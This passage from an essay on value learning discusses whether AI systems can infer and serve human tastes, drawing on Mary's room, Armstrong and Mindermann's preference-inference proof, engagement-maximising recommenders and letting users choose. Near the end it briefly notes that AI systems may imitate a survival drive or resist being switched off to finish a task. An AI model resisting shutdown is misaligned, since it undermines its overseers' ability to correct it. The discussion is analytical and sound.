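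How people act on recommendations supports Robson's view more than his argument about belief does. People spend money and time on films their friends have praised, which would be odd if they learned nothing about the film from the praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that friends and critics usually give reasons as well as verdicts, and that even very weak testimony can be enough to decide between two unfamiliar novels.

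If Robson is right about why people expect a speaker to have seen the film, a chatbot that calls a film gripping may mislead its users in the same way. It could avoid this, and still recommend the film, by saying that most viewers found it gripping.

### Knowing a taste and serving it

Suppose Mary, Frank Jackson's colour scientist, chooses the paint for a client's bedroom from inside her black-and-white room, and also knows how this client's brain will react to each shade. She could choose a red that he will love. The philosopher Earl Conee suggested in 1994 that when Mary finally sees red, she gains acquaintance with the colour rather than a new fact or ability. She could then satisfy Wollheim's principle and judge for herself whether the red is beautiful, but this would not improve the client's bedroom.

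Jackson's argument and Wollheim's principle are about knowing a value, meaning knowing what an experience is like or being entitled to call something beautiful. Serving someone's value takes an accurate idea of what would please or benefit them and a motive to provide it. A father who hates mushrooms can cook them well for a daughter who loves them. Sharing a person's taste doesn't guarantee the motive to serve it, since an art thief may love a painting as much as the collector he steals it from.

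Unlike Mary, who has complete information, AI systems work from incomplete records. A person who has been hungry can use her own experience to guess what a hungry guest wants. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues studied S.M., a woman who feels little fear because a rare disease destroyed both her amygdalae. In 1994 they reported that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces. In 2005 they found that she hardly looked at people's eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear about as well as other people did, but without the instruction she soon stopped looking at the eyes.

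S.M. could evidently recognise fear without feeling much of it, but she needed someone to tell her where to look. Language models have a similar weakness, since they mention inner states less than people do unless someone asks about them. The comparison is loose, because S.M.'s brain damage may have affected her attention directly rather than through her lack of fear.

### One behaviour, many explanations

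Miller's suspicion that a complete enough record of behaviour would reveal people's values conflicts with a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they proved that behaviour alone can't determine what someone values, even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as

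behaviour = p(R)

where R, the reward function, states how much she values each outcome, and p, the planner, is whatever turns those values into actions, including her mistakes and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any R that someone proposes, there is a p that produces exactly what the observer sees.

For example, suppose R is a person's values and p is a planner that does its best to satisfy them. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, but it describes someone who has the opposite values and always acts against them. A planner that ignores values and just lists the person's actions also fits her behaviour, and in that case R could be zero everywhere.

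Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, and the absurd pairs need very little more. A realistic account, which separates a person's values from her biases, may well be longer. To prefer it, an observer has to assume something about people, such as that a grimace usually means dislike or that regret is a sign of a mistake.

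People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and language models have read many examples, so a model can start with a sensible guess. This makes the problem less severe in practice than the proof might suggest. But the guesses will be only as good as people's understanding of each other's motives, which is probably poor for desires that people hide.

Suppose a woman scrolls through photographs of food on her phone. She looks at most of them for 2 seconds but at pictures of raw steak for 6. The table lists three explanations.

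| Explanation | Her attitude to the pictures | Why she looks for 6 seconds | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | She likes them | She looks longer at food she wants | More of them |
| Disgust | She dislikes them | She finds it hard to look away from things that revolt her | None of them |
| Habit | She doesn't care | They come first when she opens the app, and she always pauses there | Pictures of something she likes |

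Suzanne Oosterwijk (2017) found that people often chose to look at pictures of death, violence or harm when they could have avoided them, which makes the disgust explanation more plausible.

A model that predicts the woman will look for 6 seconds is right in all three cases. If its developers use it to maximise viewing time, it will show her more steak whatever her reason for looking. If she looks out of disgust, a more accurate model would be worse for her because it would more reliably find pictures that revolt her. This differs from over-optimisation because the predictions could stay accurate throughout.

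### When a drug changes her appetite

Now suppose the woman starts taking semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity that reduces appetite. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On the drug, they ate 24% less when they could eat as much as they liked. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and had a weaker preference for fatty, high-calorie foods. The researchers didn't ask them how beautiful they found pictures of food.

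If the woman looks at steak out of desire, her viewing time might follow a formula such as

viewing time = 2 + 4a

where a is her appetite, equal to 1 before the drug. If the drug lowers a to 0.25, she will look for 3 seconds. If she looks out of disgust or habit, she may well go on looking for 6. A model trained on her earlier behaviour will predict 6 seconds in every case, because nothing in its data distinguished the explanations. They become distinguishable only when her appetite changes.

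New data would soon correct the prediction, and a fall to 3 seconds would be good evidence that she had been looking out of desire. But it wouldn't show what she wants now. She may have taken the drug to escape her cravings and now be glad to see less steak. Or she may be a keen cook who took it for diabetes, misses her old pleasure in food, and wants the pictures to help revive it. She could look for 3 seconds in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, because it holds even if the observer knows how she would behave both on and off the drug.

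### Recording the body and modelling its drives

One remedy is to record how the body responds. Peter Lang and colleagues (1993) found that when people looked at photographs, their sweating increased with arousal, while activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning varied with how pleasant or unpleasant they found the photographs. Sweating could therefore help distinguish habit from desire and disgust, and facial muscle activity could help distinguish desire from disgust.

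But the body's response isn't always a good guide to what a person feels or wants. Meredith Chivers and colleagues (2010) combined many studies that compared people's reports of sexual arousal with measurements of their genital response. The two correlated at 0.66 in men but only 0.26 in women. A system that relied on the measurements instead of the reports would often contradict what women say about their own arousal. Sensors also threaten privacy. A record of what arouses or disgusts someone could reveal her sexual orientation or an eating disorder to an advertiser, possibly without her knowledge.

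Developers could instead model the drives explicitly. A model of the woman's taste would then learn how much she likes steak at each level of hunger, rather than one fixed score, perhaps using the homeostatic reward formula. It could estimate her hunger from her last meal and her medication, or use her own report. If it included a rough estimate of how much semaglutide reduces appetite, it could lower its prediction on the day she started the drug. The experiments with sweet solutions suggest that modeling drives would improve predictions about eating, but the smell and food models described earlier don't do it.

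The drawback of an explicit model is that developers have to decide which drives to include and how quickly each one changes. Hunger changes within hours, whereas *The heterogeneity of human value types* suggests that some food aversions may be fixed by the age of ten and sexual orientation may be fairly stable by twenty. Developers also still have to make assumptions about what people want. If they assume that everyone on semaglutide wants to see less food, they will be wrong about keen cooks who still want to see it. They can find and change that assumption in an explicit model, but it would be harder to find in a network that had learned it from data.

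### Giving machines needs of their own

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building machines that have something of their own at stake. Living things have to keep their bodies within certain limits to survive, and in animals with minds, feelings reflect how well they are doing this. Man and Damasio suggest making robots from soft, sensor-filled materials, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to look after themselves. They think such a robot might develop something like feelings and so care about what it does, and they hope that linking its feelings to those of other beings would make it behave ethically.

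This is only a proposal, so there is little evidence about how well such a robot would serve people's tastes. Its needs would also differ from a person's. It might need to recharge its battery or repair a tear, and neither resembles human hunger. Even if engineers gave it a close copy of that hunger, it could be hungry when its user was full. It would still have to find out whether she was hungry, and it might judge her state by its own, as people often do.

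A machine with its own needs would also have a reason to put them before its user's. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that any evolved being will have a survival instinct and interests of its own, so people can at best form an alliance with it. Engineers can in principle build an AI system that values people's well-being and values its own survival only as a means to that. On this view, an AI system's lack of competing drives is an advantage.

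A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes the same point about beauty. An AI system can understand people's aesthetic preferences without sharing them, and the commenter thinks sharing them would be a nuisance, because the system might demand pot plants in its data centre. The essay's author adds that an AI system planning a city needs to know and respect that people like flowers, but doesn't need to like them itself.

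The commenter also warns that copying human values into a machine would copy ambition and the wish to dominate. This is a serious objection to giving machines every human drive, but Man and Damasio propose something narrower.

However, a system without bodily drives may still have competing interests. The essay acknowledges that language models trained on human writing can imitate people's drive to survive. A system may also resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its task. And a system with no appetites can still have a bad goal, such as keeping someone looking at her phone. So the argument is a good reason not to add drives, but developers would still need to give the system a motive to serve people well.

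### Leaving the choice to the person

A much simpler remedy is for the system to offer a few options and let the person choose. Her hunger, medication and mood can then affect the decision without anyone measuring them. This also addresses Nguyen's concern, because she still does some of the work of deciding what she finds beautiful. In the steak example, the app could ask whether she wants to see more pictures like these. Her answer would distinguish desire from disgust far more easily than sensors could.

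The main drawback is that this takes her time and attention. An assistant is of little use if she has to approve every picture and meal. The system also keeps a good deal of influence, since it decides which options she sees. If it selects them to maximise viewing time, all five pictures it offers her may be of steak.

People are also poor judges of what they will want in another bodily state. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, when they would probably be full, 42% chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 26% if they had recently eaten. Having a body didn't enable the hungry workers to set their present hunger aside. Instead of simply recording their choices and preserving the error, an assistant designed to account for it could have asked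 them again after lunch.

Miller's example of the teenager with anorexia is a harder case, because she might well give the same answer if asked again. A system that only offered her choices could help her starve, but most other people would find it intolerable if a system overruled them whenever their choices conflicted with its sensor readings. The case for letting people choose is strongest when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as with most choices of pictures or dinners.
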